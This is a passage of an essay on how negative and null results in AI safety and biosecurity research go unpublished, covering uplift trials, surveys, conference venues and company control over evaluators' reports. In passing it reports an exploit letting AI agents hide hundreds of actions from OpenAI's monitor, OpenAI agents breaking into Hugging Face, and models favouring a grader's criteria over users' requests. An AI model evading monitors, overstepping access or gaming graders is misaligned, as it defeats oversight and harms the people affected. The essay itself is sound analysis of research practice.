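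Researchers with no model to sell can also overstate a null result. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a study by the research organisation RAND with 15 teams of three. RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. Walsh thought this might overstate the result, which was about written plans. He also warned that studies funded by AI companies will always appear to have a conflict of interest, while independent groups may lack access to unreleased or modified models.

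Hong's trial was only partly independent of the companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

Pre-registration alone does not solve the problem of incentives. A company could register a trial with 20 people, follow the plan exactly and find no effect. The plan would also need to set a minimum uplift that the data must rule out, like Gringras's equivalence margin. Hong and colleagues report no such margin, and their trial did not rule out a doubling of the completion rate.

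A comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a forum post about later tests, describes another way to rule out a danger, in which testers choose a task clearly easier than the real threat and check whether the model clearly fails. Hong's trial was easier than a real project in several respects, since participants had a working laboratory and could attempt the tasks separately. But four people with language models completed all the core tasks, so the group didn't clearly fail. Five people without language models also completed them, which is a reason not to credit the models for the successes, but the tasks were still achievable.

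When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Because this rule requires evidence of safety, an inconclusive trial leads to more caution and gives the company a reason to pay for a larger trial.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven companies, of which only Anthropic had reported a human trial, with groups of eight to ten people. A trial that small can reliably detect only effects larger than one standard deviation.

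### How quickly the result ages

Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Opus 4.1 became available in the trial's last week. By the time the paper appeared six months later, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

A null result about a dangerous ability becomes outdated sooner than a positive one. If beginners had done much better with mid-2025 models than without them, they would presumably do at least as well with stronger models and similar safeguards. The null result gives far less information about newer models. Positive findings can also become outdated, as Turner and Kurzeja's did between two versions of Gemini.

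Molecular cloning, the only task on which people with language models did worse, illustrates how uncertain the extrapolation is. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials. Yet OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), published four months after the trial ended, reports that GPT-5 made a cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. The earlier failure is therefore a poor guide to later models, although this result doesn't show that a beginner could get the same help.

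Users may also improve. Participants had four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those given access to them never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues observe that heavier users were no more successful at cell culture and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. However, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong link remains possible.

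Active Site calls its result a snapshot and intends to repeat the trial. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

Developers treat the evidence differently in their 2026 system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the model's help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons "limited", but is uncertain how much it might speed up people who already have expertise. Hong's trial can't reduce that uncertainty because it recruited only beginners. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists two biology uplift trials of its own.

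Anthropic relied less on the absence of an effect when it released a more powerful model in June 2026. According to Anthropic, the general-use version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that block high-risk biology tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. The safety of the general-use version therefore depends on how well its safeguards work, which testers can measure directly and retest whenever the model changes.

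Another approach is to compare a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already assessed as very low. Such a comparison can make a new trial unnecessary, but it relies on the earlier evidence. If that evidence were an underpowered null result, the same uncertainty would apply to each new model declared "no more capable".

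A lack of statistical significance still serves as reassurance in some routine tests. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that the model performs "on par" with its predecessor at avoiding prohibited content, and that most of the declines are not statistically significant. These tests don't concern biology, but the inference is the same as in 2024. OpenAI would need an equivalence test to support "on par".

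## How conferences and careers treat failed methods

Some negative results may be welcome, such as a company's finding that its model doesn't help beginners build a virus, but researchers are seldom relieved to learn that a safety method they spent four months on doesn't work. Suppose a doctoral student trains a monitor to spot deceptive answers, and it does no better than asking a second model whether each answer looks honest. She first checks her code for bugs. If she finds none, she has to spend several weeks writing a paper for reviewers who want an improvement on the best existing score. Even if they accept it, it may count for less with employers and funders than a success would. At any point she could start a new project instead, and nobody outside her group would hear about the monitor.

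### How far null results get

The publisher Springer Nature has some of the best figures on where such results stop on the way to publication. For *The state of null results*, Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025) surveyed 11,069 researchers in 166 countries. They defined a null result as any outcome that does not confirm the desired hypothesis, including a new method that brings no significant improvement. The term therefore covers both negative and inconclusive results.

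Fifty-three percent of respondents had worked on a project that produced only or mostly null results. Although 98% saw some value in sharing such results and 85% called it important, far fewer had submitted a paper.

| Stage | People | Share of those with null results |
|---|---|---|
| Had null results | 7,057 | 100% |
| Shared them in some way, or tried to | about 4,800 | 68% |
| Submitted a paper based mostly on them to a journal | 2,119 | 30% |
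| Had their latest such paper accepted | 1,228 | 17% |

Roughly 70% of these people stopped before submitting anything to a journal, and journals rejected the latest paper of another 11%. Most of the loss therefore happens before any reviewer sees a paper, although authors may hold back because they expect a rejection. The table counts people rather than results, so someone who had five failed projects and submitted a paper on one of them appears as a submitter. The share of null results that reach a journal is presumably below 30%. The first row's 7,057 is 64% of the sample, and Emery and colleagues don't reconcile this with their 53%.

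The survey had no category for computer science, and Emery's team doesn't say where computer scientists placed themselves. In engineering, the nearest category, 44% had produced null results, compared with 60% in biology. Engineers and materials scientists were the least likely to share null results, and 36% had never tried to do so. Engineers' ideas may still fail as often as biologists' ideas. People who can change a design and retest it the same afternoon may keep going until something works, and never think of the earlier versions as null results. Machine learning researchers often work this way too.

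The sample has other weaknesses. Springer Nature recruited people through its own mailing lists, websites and social media accounts, and Emery and colleagues warn that those who feel strongly about null results may have been more likely to respond. If so, the true submission rate is probably lower. Almost half the respondents worked in medicine or biology. All respondents had published before and expected to publish again, so the survey missed anyone who had left research after a failed project.

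The 98% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. The question was why null results should be shared, "if at all", and respondents chose from a list of good reasons. Springer Nature also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it publishes journals that accept null results and recommends that funders pay the open-access costs for them.

### Why authors stop

The evidence that authors withhold negative results because they doubt their own implementation is mostly anecdotal. Emery and colleagues offered respondents 14 possible concerns about publishing null results, and none was that the experiment might be faulty. The doubt is reasonable in machine learning, because a bug can make a good method look useless without causing an error message. Palm's team, whose simulated robot hardly learned to walk, had to run further experiments to rule out the worst bugs. A bug can also produce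 a good score, for instance by letting test questions leak into the training data, but an author with a good score has much less reason to look for bugs.

Opinions about how long it takes to write up a failure are easier to find than measurements. The survey's respondents included 1,489 people who had null results and thought it important to share them, but had never tried to. Only 20% of them said that publishing would take too long, while 69% expected journals to reject the paper, 52% didn't know which journal to send it to, and 37% hadn't known that they could publish null results.

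The time it takes to publish a negative result is hard to separate from rejection, because each rejection adds work. A medical researcher in Denmark described a paper that went through two rounds of review and six months of extra work before the journal rejected it. The team then spent two years trying 11 more journals, and had to make the paper sound less negative before one accepted it.

Researchers who did submit null results fared better than pessimists expected. Journals accepted 58% of their latest null papers and rejected 37%. But people presumably submit their strongest null results, and some of the accepted papers had already been rejected elsewhere. Emery and colleagues also have no acceptance rate for positive papers to compare with the 58%. Among researchers whose papers were rejected, 93% thought the null results had played a part, but they couldn't know how the same study would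 have fared with a positive result.

The 58% figure is also a poor guide to how a failed safety method would fare at a machine learning conference. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track papers, or 24.5%. That rate covers papers of every kind in a single round of review, whereas the journal figure can include papers accepted on the fourth attempt.

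The claim that employers and funders discourage work on failures by rewarding accepted papers and citations is plausible but rests mostly on argument. Emery and colleagues asked authors about their careers but did not examine any hiring or funding decisions. Among the 1,228 who had published null papers, 20% reported a benefit to their career and 6% reported harm. Overall, 72% reported some benefit, most often a new hypothesis or method (39%), help finding faults in their methods (29%) or the prevention of duplicate work (28%). Another 20% of answers were classed as negative outcomes, but many of these were worries, such as a fear that peers would think less of the author. One American physicist reported losing a grant after publishing evidence that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases, even though other researchers cited the paper often.

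A useful negative result can get few citations because it discourages further work on the topic. A materials scientist in the survey had shown that one line of research on removing sulphur from coal existed only because of false positives. Work in the area almost stopped, so hardly anyone was left to cite the paper. Of all respondents, 13% said they had cancelled planned research because of someone else's null result, an effect that citation counts don't capture.

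Support from funders seems limited. More than half of respondents (55%) knew of no support for sharing null results from their funder, their institution or a journal. Only 9% knew of a funder that gave recognition or incentives for publishing them. The share who knew of any kind of funder support is unclear, because the survey's online chapter *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* gives 21% in its text and 32% in its table. People who knew of some support were slightly more likely to have submitted a null paper (34%, against 30% overall). The support may have encouraged them, or they may have looked for it because they wanted to publish null results.

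None of these figures is specific to AI safety, so any claim about its funders or training programmes has to rest on analogy. Someone on a three-month research placement who learns in the tenth week that a method doesn't work has two or three weeks left to find out why, write it up and have something to show the next employer. They would naturally spend that time on a variation that might succeed. The survey only weakly supports this account. Early-career researchers were less likely than senior ones to have shared null results (59% against 75%), but senior researchers have also had more years to do so.

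### The case against judging papers by their scores

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argue that machine learning reviewers put too much weight on performance, a question that surveys of scientists in general can't settle. Their paper, *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They admit that reviewers had rejected some of their other papers for uncompetitive results, but deny that their argument is a vendetta.

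Karl and colleagues distinguish two types of negative result. In the first, a new method fails to beat existing ones. In the second, which includes failed replications and newly discovered weaknesses, an established method does worse than expected. They think the second type is easier to publish, and some examples have been very influential. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues described how the training signal in recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, can fade over long sequences. That finding led to the long short-term memory network, which was designed to avoid the problem.

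The paper's formal definition of a negative result is too broad. It covers any case where researchers cannot reject the hypothesis that a method is no better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems, even if the experiment had only ten test questions. The paper later adds that an experiment must discriminate well enough to give confident results, and the definition should include that condition.

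They argue in part that predictive performance is a poor measure of a paper's worth. They cite Roberts and colleagues, who found 2,212 studies of machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course, examined the 62 most promising, and judged none of the models clinically useful. They also cite an analysis of prediction contests, which found that the winners' reported gains in several contests were smaller than the noise in the evaluation. If a gain of 0.3 points is within the noise, a reviewer has little reason to accept a paper that reports it and reject an otherwise identical paper that reports a loss of 0.3. The COVID-19 studies show that good published scores can mislead, but they do not show that papers about failures would have served doctors better.

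The rest of the case, about incentives and waste, relies more on argument. Researchers who need publications will avoid risky ideas, and groups with more computing power find it easier to beat the best score. Karl and colleagues claim that many interesting ideas go unpublished as a result, but acknowledge that this is conjecture. As an example of waste, they note that two teams independently developed similar image-recognition networks, GoogLeNet and VGG, at about the same time. Readers could see the duplication because both networks worked. If both had failed, a third team might have tried the same thing.

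Proposed remedies range from teaching students about failures to paying for replications. One of the easiest is to ask competition winners to describe what they tried before the winning entry, as a 2022 contest on identifying wildlife in photographs did. Winners are already guaranteed a publication, so they lose nothing by reporting failed attempts, and a few extra paragraphs take far less work than a separate paper.

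Karl and colleagues also suggest splitting review into two phases. Authors would first submit a short version with the idea and experimental set-up but no results. Reviewers would make an initial decision on that version, then check the full paper for soundness and quality. Unlike the workshops that accepted papers before the experiments, this would let authors submit finished work without delay. But it would offer less protection than those workshops did, because authors could still choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data or never submit the failures, and reviewers could still find a reason to reject a disappointing paper in the second phase.

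Another proposal is to have authors explain at submission why their negative result is valuable, or to give them a right to protest if they think it counted too heavily against them. Karl and colleagues concede that author rebuttals already do some of this. They repeatedly answer objections, such as the concern that reviewers would come to favour fashionable failures, by saying that a healthy review process can handle them. This answer is weak because the paper's main complaint is that reviewers rely on scores as a shortcut.

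### Where a failed method can appear

In April 2026 NeurIPS created a category for negative results in its main track. Authors choose a "contribution type" when they submit, and reviewers apply the criteria for that type. Under the reviewer guidelines, a negative result must contradict a popular belief, change how researchers approach an important question, and include deeper analysis than a report that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped. Authors do not have to offer a solution.

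The announcement's two example papers suggest that the category may be narrow. One proves that a risk score cannot, in general, satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. The other shows that the usual explanations for why simpler models work on new data can't account for neural networks. Both are important, but neither reports a new method that failed. The student with the monitor might do better under the "general" type, where the guidelines say that insights from evaluating existing methods are as valuable as new methods. No acceptance figures by type seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

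Two workshop series are more welcoming to failed methods. ICBINB, short for "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", explicitly invited papers on failures in alignment and safety tuning to its 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Its organisers ask for a clearly specified problem, a solution from earlier research, the disappointing outcome with numbers, and an investigation of the cause. In 2020, ICBINB told its reviewers to reward understanding, transparency and reproducibility rather than high performance. The *reviewer guidelines* (2026) likewise ask about rigour, new insight and clarity, and let reviewers nominate papers for prizes for the most surprising and the best-explained negative results.

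The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2026), which covers language technology, accepts many kinds of paper, including ones about simple baselines that work suspiciously well and results that change with the hardware. Among papers on failed techniques, its organisers particularly want ones about techniques that many practitioners would think reasonable to try, with at least a hypothesis about why they failed. In 2026 they also planned to have authors name the work that reported the original positive result, so that both sides could discuss it.

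| Outlet in 2026 | What it suits | Main hurdle | What the author gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBINB | A promising solution that fell short | An investigation of the cause | A workshop paper of up to four pages |
| Insights workshop | Failed techniques and flawed evaluations | A lesson that others can use | A workshop paper of up to four pages |
| NeurIPS negative results | A finding that overturns a common belief | High bar for significance and surprise | A main conference paper |
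| NeurIPS reproducibility track | A test of published claims | Prior acceptance by a journal | A journal paper and a conference presentation |

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as an exercise in repeating published experiments. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) confirms that the challenge became an official NeurIPS track that year. The organisers write that standard measures of novelty don't easily reward such work, and that they had to build a path to publication and recognition before researchers would put serious effort into it. They value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

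In its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), NeurIPS describes its official reproducibility track as an experiment and says that the papers are not part of its proceedings. Authors must first get their paper accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews submissions openly and all year round, so they can revise with expert feedback instead of waiting for the next conference deadline. A committee then checks whether the paper suits the track. TMLR also gives certificates to reproducibility papers, including one in May 2026 for a repeat of a study on fairness in reinforcement learning.

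NeurIPS accepted 16 papers to the track, while its main track had accepted more than 5,000 the year before. The track covers only claims that leading machine learning conferences and journals have published since 2025, so most failed methods don't qualify. A team whose own new idea failed would have to submit elsewhere, and so, apparently, would someone testing a safety claim that had appeared only in a company report or on a forum.

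### What makes a failure informative

Reviewers have good reason to be suspicious of failures. A method can fail because the idea is wrong or because the authors made a mistake, and a low score looks the same in both cases. Suppose a working method fails if there is a serious bug and succeeds otherwise, while a useless method always fails. The table shows how likely it is that a method works, given that it failed a test.

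| Belief beforehand that the method works | If 30% of such projects have a serious bug | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 5% |
| 90% | 73% | 31% |

If an idea had an even chance of working, a failure in careful work is nearly conclusive evidence against it, but a failure in sloppy work leaves a real possibility that the idea was good. Failures are hardest to interpret when almost everyone expected the idea to work, because a bug is often the more likely explanation. NeurIPS and the prize-givers at ICBINB ask for surprising results, so they select the failures that most need checking, which helps to justify the demand for a deeper analysis.

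Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can also come from mistakes, lucky settings or well-chosen datasets. They are right, and reviewers should be stricter about positive papers too. But a bug that lowers a method's score is more likely to remain in a negative paper, because its author can stop work without finding the bug, while an author who wants a positive result has a reason to keep debugging until the score improves. Karl and colleagues accept that people associate implementation errors more with negative results, and they consider clear, usable code even more important for those papers.

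Besides publishing her code, the student could use it to train a monitor that other researchers have already shown to work, and check that it reaches the published score. She could also add an obvious signal to some of the deceptive answers and see whether her monitor detects it. Passing either check would make a serious bug less likely. She would still need to show that she had tuned her monitor about as carefully as the one she compared it with, and that her test was large enough to detect a useful improvement.

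None of this requires her to know why the monitor failed. Karl and colleagues would prefer an explanation but would accept an intuition and some open questions, or failing that, a comment on whether the cause is worth pursuing. That flexibility is sensible because early explanations are often wrong. The NYU group first thought debate failed because the arguers didn't reply to each other, but later evidence pointed more towards the judges' access to the story. DeepMind's researchers couldn't choose between several explanations for the failure of their sparse autoencoders, so they might have struggled to meet the NeurIPS standard, although their result contradicted a popular belief. A company choosing a monitor can use a competent test on its own model even if nobody can explain the result.

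Reviewers also need to know that the idea was worth trying. There is no limit to the number of bad ideas, and automated researchers can now test them with little effort, so a conference that accepted every sound negative result could soon have little room for anything else. Karl and colleagues agree that a predictable failure is usually not worth publishing.

Requiring negative results to be surprising excludes ordinary failures. If 90 of 100 plausible safety methods don't work, most of those failures will surprise nobody, yet researchers need to know about them to estimate how often such methods succeed. A better test would be whether a method is plausible enough that another team might try it, which is close to what the Insights workshop asks of failed techniques. Such failures may not need a full paper. ICBINB accepts two-page papers that only describe a challenge and the negative outcome,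 and the student could probably write one in a few days.

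## Company control over unfavourable findings

Researchers at an AI company, unlike doctoral students, usually need their employer's permission to publish their results. The employer may want to withhold a failed method, such as a monitor that misses deceptive answers, or a finding that makes a product or AI in general look bad, such as a chatbot repeating people's personal data. A failed method that never reached a product is much less embarrassing. The best-known accusations against Google, DeepMind and OpenAI almost all concern products or AI in general, so they are only weak evidence that companies hide failed methods.

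### Google's request for a positive tone

In 2020 Google added a review of papers on "sensitive topics" to its usual checks for problems such as leaked trade secrets. According to *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020), the topics included bias in Google's own services, self-driving vehicles, China, the oil industry and systems that recommend content. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting some work, such as facial analysis.

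Eight current and former employees told Dave and Dastin about Google's extra review. Four staff researchers, including the senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, said they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harms. Dave and Dastin, who also drew on internal webpages, correspondence and a draft, reported that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

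The best-documented case is a paper on recommendation systems, which services like YouTube use to choose what people see. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding from "the real challenges". The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead credited these systems with promoting accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google products.

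The evidence on two other papers is thinner. One source said authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after company reviewers asked them to. Another described a draft on how language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. The authors removed a discussion of copyright and European privacy law after the company's review, but still published the finding.

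All three papers concerned products or the technology, and all three were published. A reader looking for gaps in Google's list of publications would therefore have found none, and could have learned what changed only from the drafts. Readers of the antidepressant literature similarly could not see that authors had switched outcomes.

Google declined to comment on the story. In a statement the same month, Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said the company was working to improve its paper reviews and had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the past year. Readers can't tell from that number what reviewers had removed from the papers.

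Dean was responding to a separate dispute over a paper by Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell. Gebru said Google had fired her after she questioned an order not to publish the paper, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dean complained that the paper described potential harms without discussing efforts under way to address them. Dave and Dastin could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

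### DeepMind's embargo

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. It cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The alleged rules, summarised in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), included several approvals before publication and a six-month embargo on certain papers. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or show Gemini to be weaker than rivals such as GPT-4.

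DeepMind also blocked some papers outright, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so protecting Gemini can't have been the only motive. ITdaily reports that DeepMind didn't want to appear "hostile". Withholding this work deprived users of OpenAI's models of a warning about the weaknesses.

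DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. It acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to the 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory.

The reported complaints concern products and commercially useful discoveries, and none involves a failed safety method. The rules could in principle cover a failed method, since learning that an approach doesn't work can save a competitor several months. But DeepMind's researchers published their negative results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, weeks before the Financial Times story. Turner and Kurzeja had also published their failure with steering vectors on Gemini, though that result doesn't reflect badly on Gemini, since it showed that a newer version responds well to prompts.

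These examples show only that some failures get published. The approvals may be a bigger obstacle than the embargo, because a researcher with a negative result and little to gain from publishing it may not bother to seek approval. This is a guess, and the published accounts offer no direct evidence for it.

### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy, such as lost jobs. WIRED relied on four sources, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at the company, had left in September. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of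 Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of the team had left.

OpenAI allegedly preferred to publicise favourable findings, such as a claim that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the company's chief economist reported to its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who is known for damage control. This reporting line gives the research team's management an interest in how the team's findings look, but doesn't prove that anyone blocked a paper.

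OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring the chief economist. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that he didn't want to avoid hard subjects, but that a company that releases AI must also take responsibility for the outcomes. Neither reply fully answers the allegation, because a growing team can still leave out unfavourable results.

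This episode concerns the effects of the technology, not a failed method or a safety test. But it is consistent with an earlier complaint from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. When he left in 2024, he wrote that the company's high profile and many layers of review made it hard to publish on everything he considered important. Fortune (2024) also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

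Google's episode has the best evidence of the three, because the reporters could compare a draft with the published paper. The accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI depend mostly on anonymous sources, many of them former employees. Former employees may be unusually dissatisfied, but current employees risk their jobs if they talk to reporters.

### The companies' reasons

Companies have legitimate reasons to control what their researchers publish, such as protecting trade secrets. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic counts details about training and computing power as trade secrets, and also worries that some information would help malicious users. These concerns can justify leaving a model's architecture out of a paper, but they are a poor reason to withhold a benchmark on which the model did badly, since the score needn't reveal how the model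 was built.

A better reason for delay is responsible disclosure, which gives a developer time to fix a flaw before it is made public. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Publishing the details immediately would have shown others how to evade the monitor. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

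That review is the clearest example here of an unfavourable finding about a safety method, and because OpenAI was relying on the monitor, the finding also reflected badly on the company. Responsible disclosure can justify silence until a fix is in place, but not afterwards. DeepMind's scientists described their embargo as a way to protect a commercial lead, and that reason for silence has no comparable end point.

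Unfavourable findings can also create legal risk for a company. Google warned its researchers that seemingly inoffensive projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one was the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After such a case, a lawyer may advise a company to write down less or to avoid looking for problems. That would protect the company but harm anyone who relies on its reports.

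Research priorities are probably the most important reason that results on failed methods go unpublished. DeepMind gives more resources to teams working on Gemini products than to research teams, according to ITdaily. If managers move a team to product work after an experiment fails, the results may stay in its notes, where other researchers can't see them, even though no one tried to hide them.

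### Bad news that companies publish

Companies do publish findings that make their models look bad, such as Anthropic's 2025 warning about Claude Opus 4 and weapons. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, worked with OpenAI and found that models can increasingly prioritise a grader's criteria over users' requests as training progresses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists this among several joint studies. After the Hugging Face break-in, other cases of misbehaving models emerged, including one involving an Australian government website.

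Some of these findings would have been hard to hide. OpenAI could not have kept the break-in to itself, because Hugging Face was the victim. An internal benchmark result or an economist's forecast of job losses is easier to hide, because no outside victim can complain.

Promises also make a difference, because people notice when a company breaks one. When Google DeepMind was late with its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60 British lawmakers wrote a letter accusing it of breaking its safety pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They could not have written a similar letter about an unflattering comparison with GPT-4, because nobody outside the company knew whether one existed.

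A safety warning can also help sell a product, because a developer that describes its model as dangerously good at biology is telling customers that the model is good at biology. Losing to a rival on a benchmark has no such benefit. A forecast of mass job losses also implies a capable product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly made such forecasts in public, while OpenAI's researchers say their company avoided the subject. Commercial interest alone can't explain why the two competitors differed.

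Companies have published some unfavourable findings, so they don't suppress all of them. Nobody can calculate what share they publish, because no regulator holds records of AI companies' internal experiments like the FDA's records of antidepressant trials. Companies also choose the wording and timing of their own reports, so it matters what outsiders are allowed to publish.

### Who controls an outside evaluator's report

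In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". These public commitments included a right to publish, at least in general terms, but OpenAI added the condition that companies should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

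Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

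Anthropic announced terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company gave up any veto over their findings on risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the nonprofit's conditions, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's.

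| Evaluator and company | Right to publish | What the company may redact, or ask to | What readers can learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with no veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance | That METR disputes them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Only with approval | Not reported | Not reported |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | A broad summary only | Sensitive information | Nothing from the evaluators |
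| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence | How they affect the conclusions |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Such a veto matters even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose ten evaluators each examine a model, and four find a serious fault. If the company approves all six favourable reports but only one of the other four, readers will see a fault in one report out of seven instead of four out of ten. There is no sign that Anthropic has refused SecureBio permission to publish, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. But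 readers can't learn much from the absence of a bad report if the company could have blocked it.

The summer review of OpenAI's monitor was more restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although OpenAI later described such disclosure as normal. The review preceded the September commitments, and the evaluators expected more openness in future. Still, other teams building monitors would presumably have learned more from the longer report. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards.

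Transluce's terms are better, but they have a serious exception. If the worst behaviour appears in a model that OpenAI uses internally and never releases, Transluce can't publish that result. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful oversight but doesn't inform other researchers. Transluce also plans to publish which access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. That would let readers see some of the gaps in the assessment, much as a public registry lets them ask about a study that never appeared.

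Apollo's agreement with OpenAI rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps keep rumours out of the report, though it also gives OpenAI some influence over information that may not be written down anywhere. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

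A company can also influence a report by controlling what evaluators can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that OpenAI's assessors had narrow scopes and no access to its internal messaging system. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also describes a rule that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

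Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and considers the programme well short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so they know the subject well, but they are in dispute with the company.

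That investigation shows how a company can influence a report without a veto. METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by the findings. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

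That worry will persist as long as companies choose their own evaluators. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that AI executives signed the same month includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

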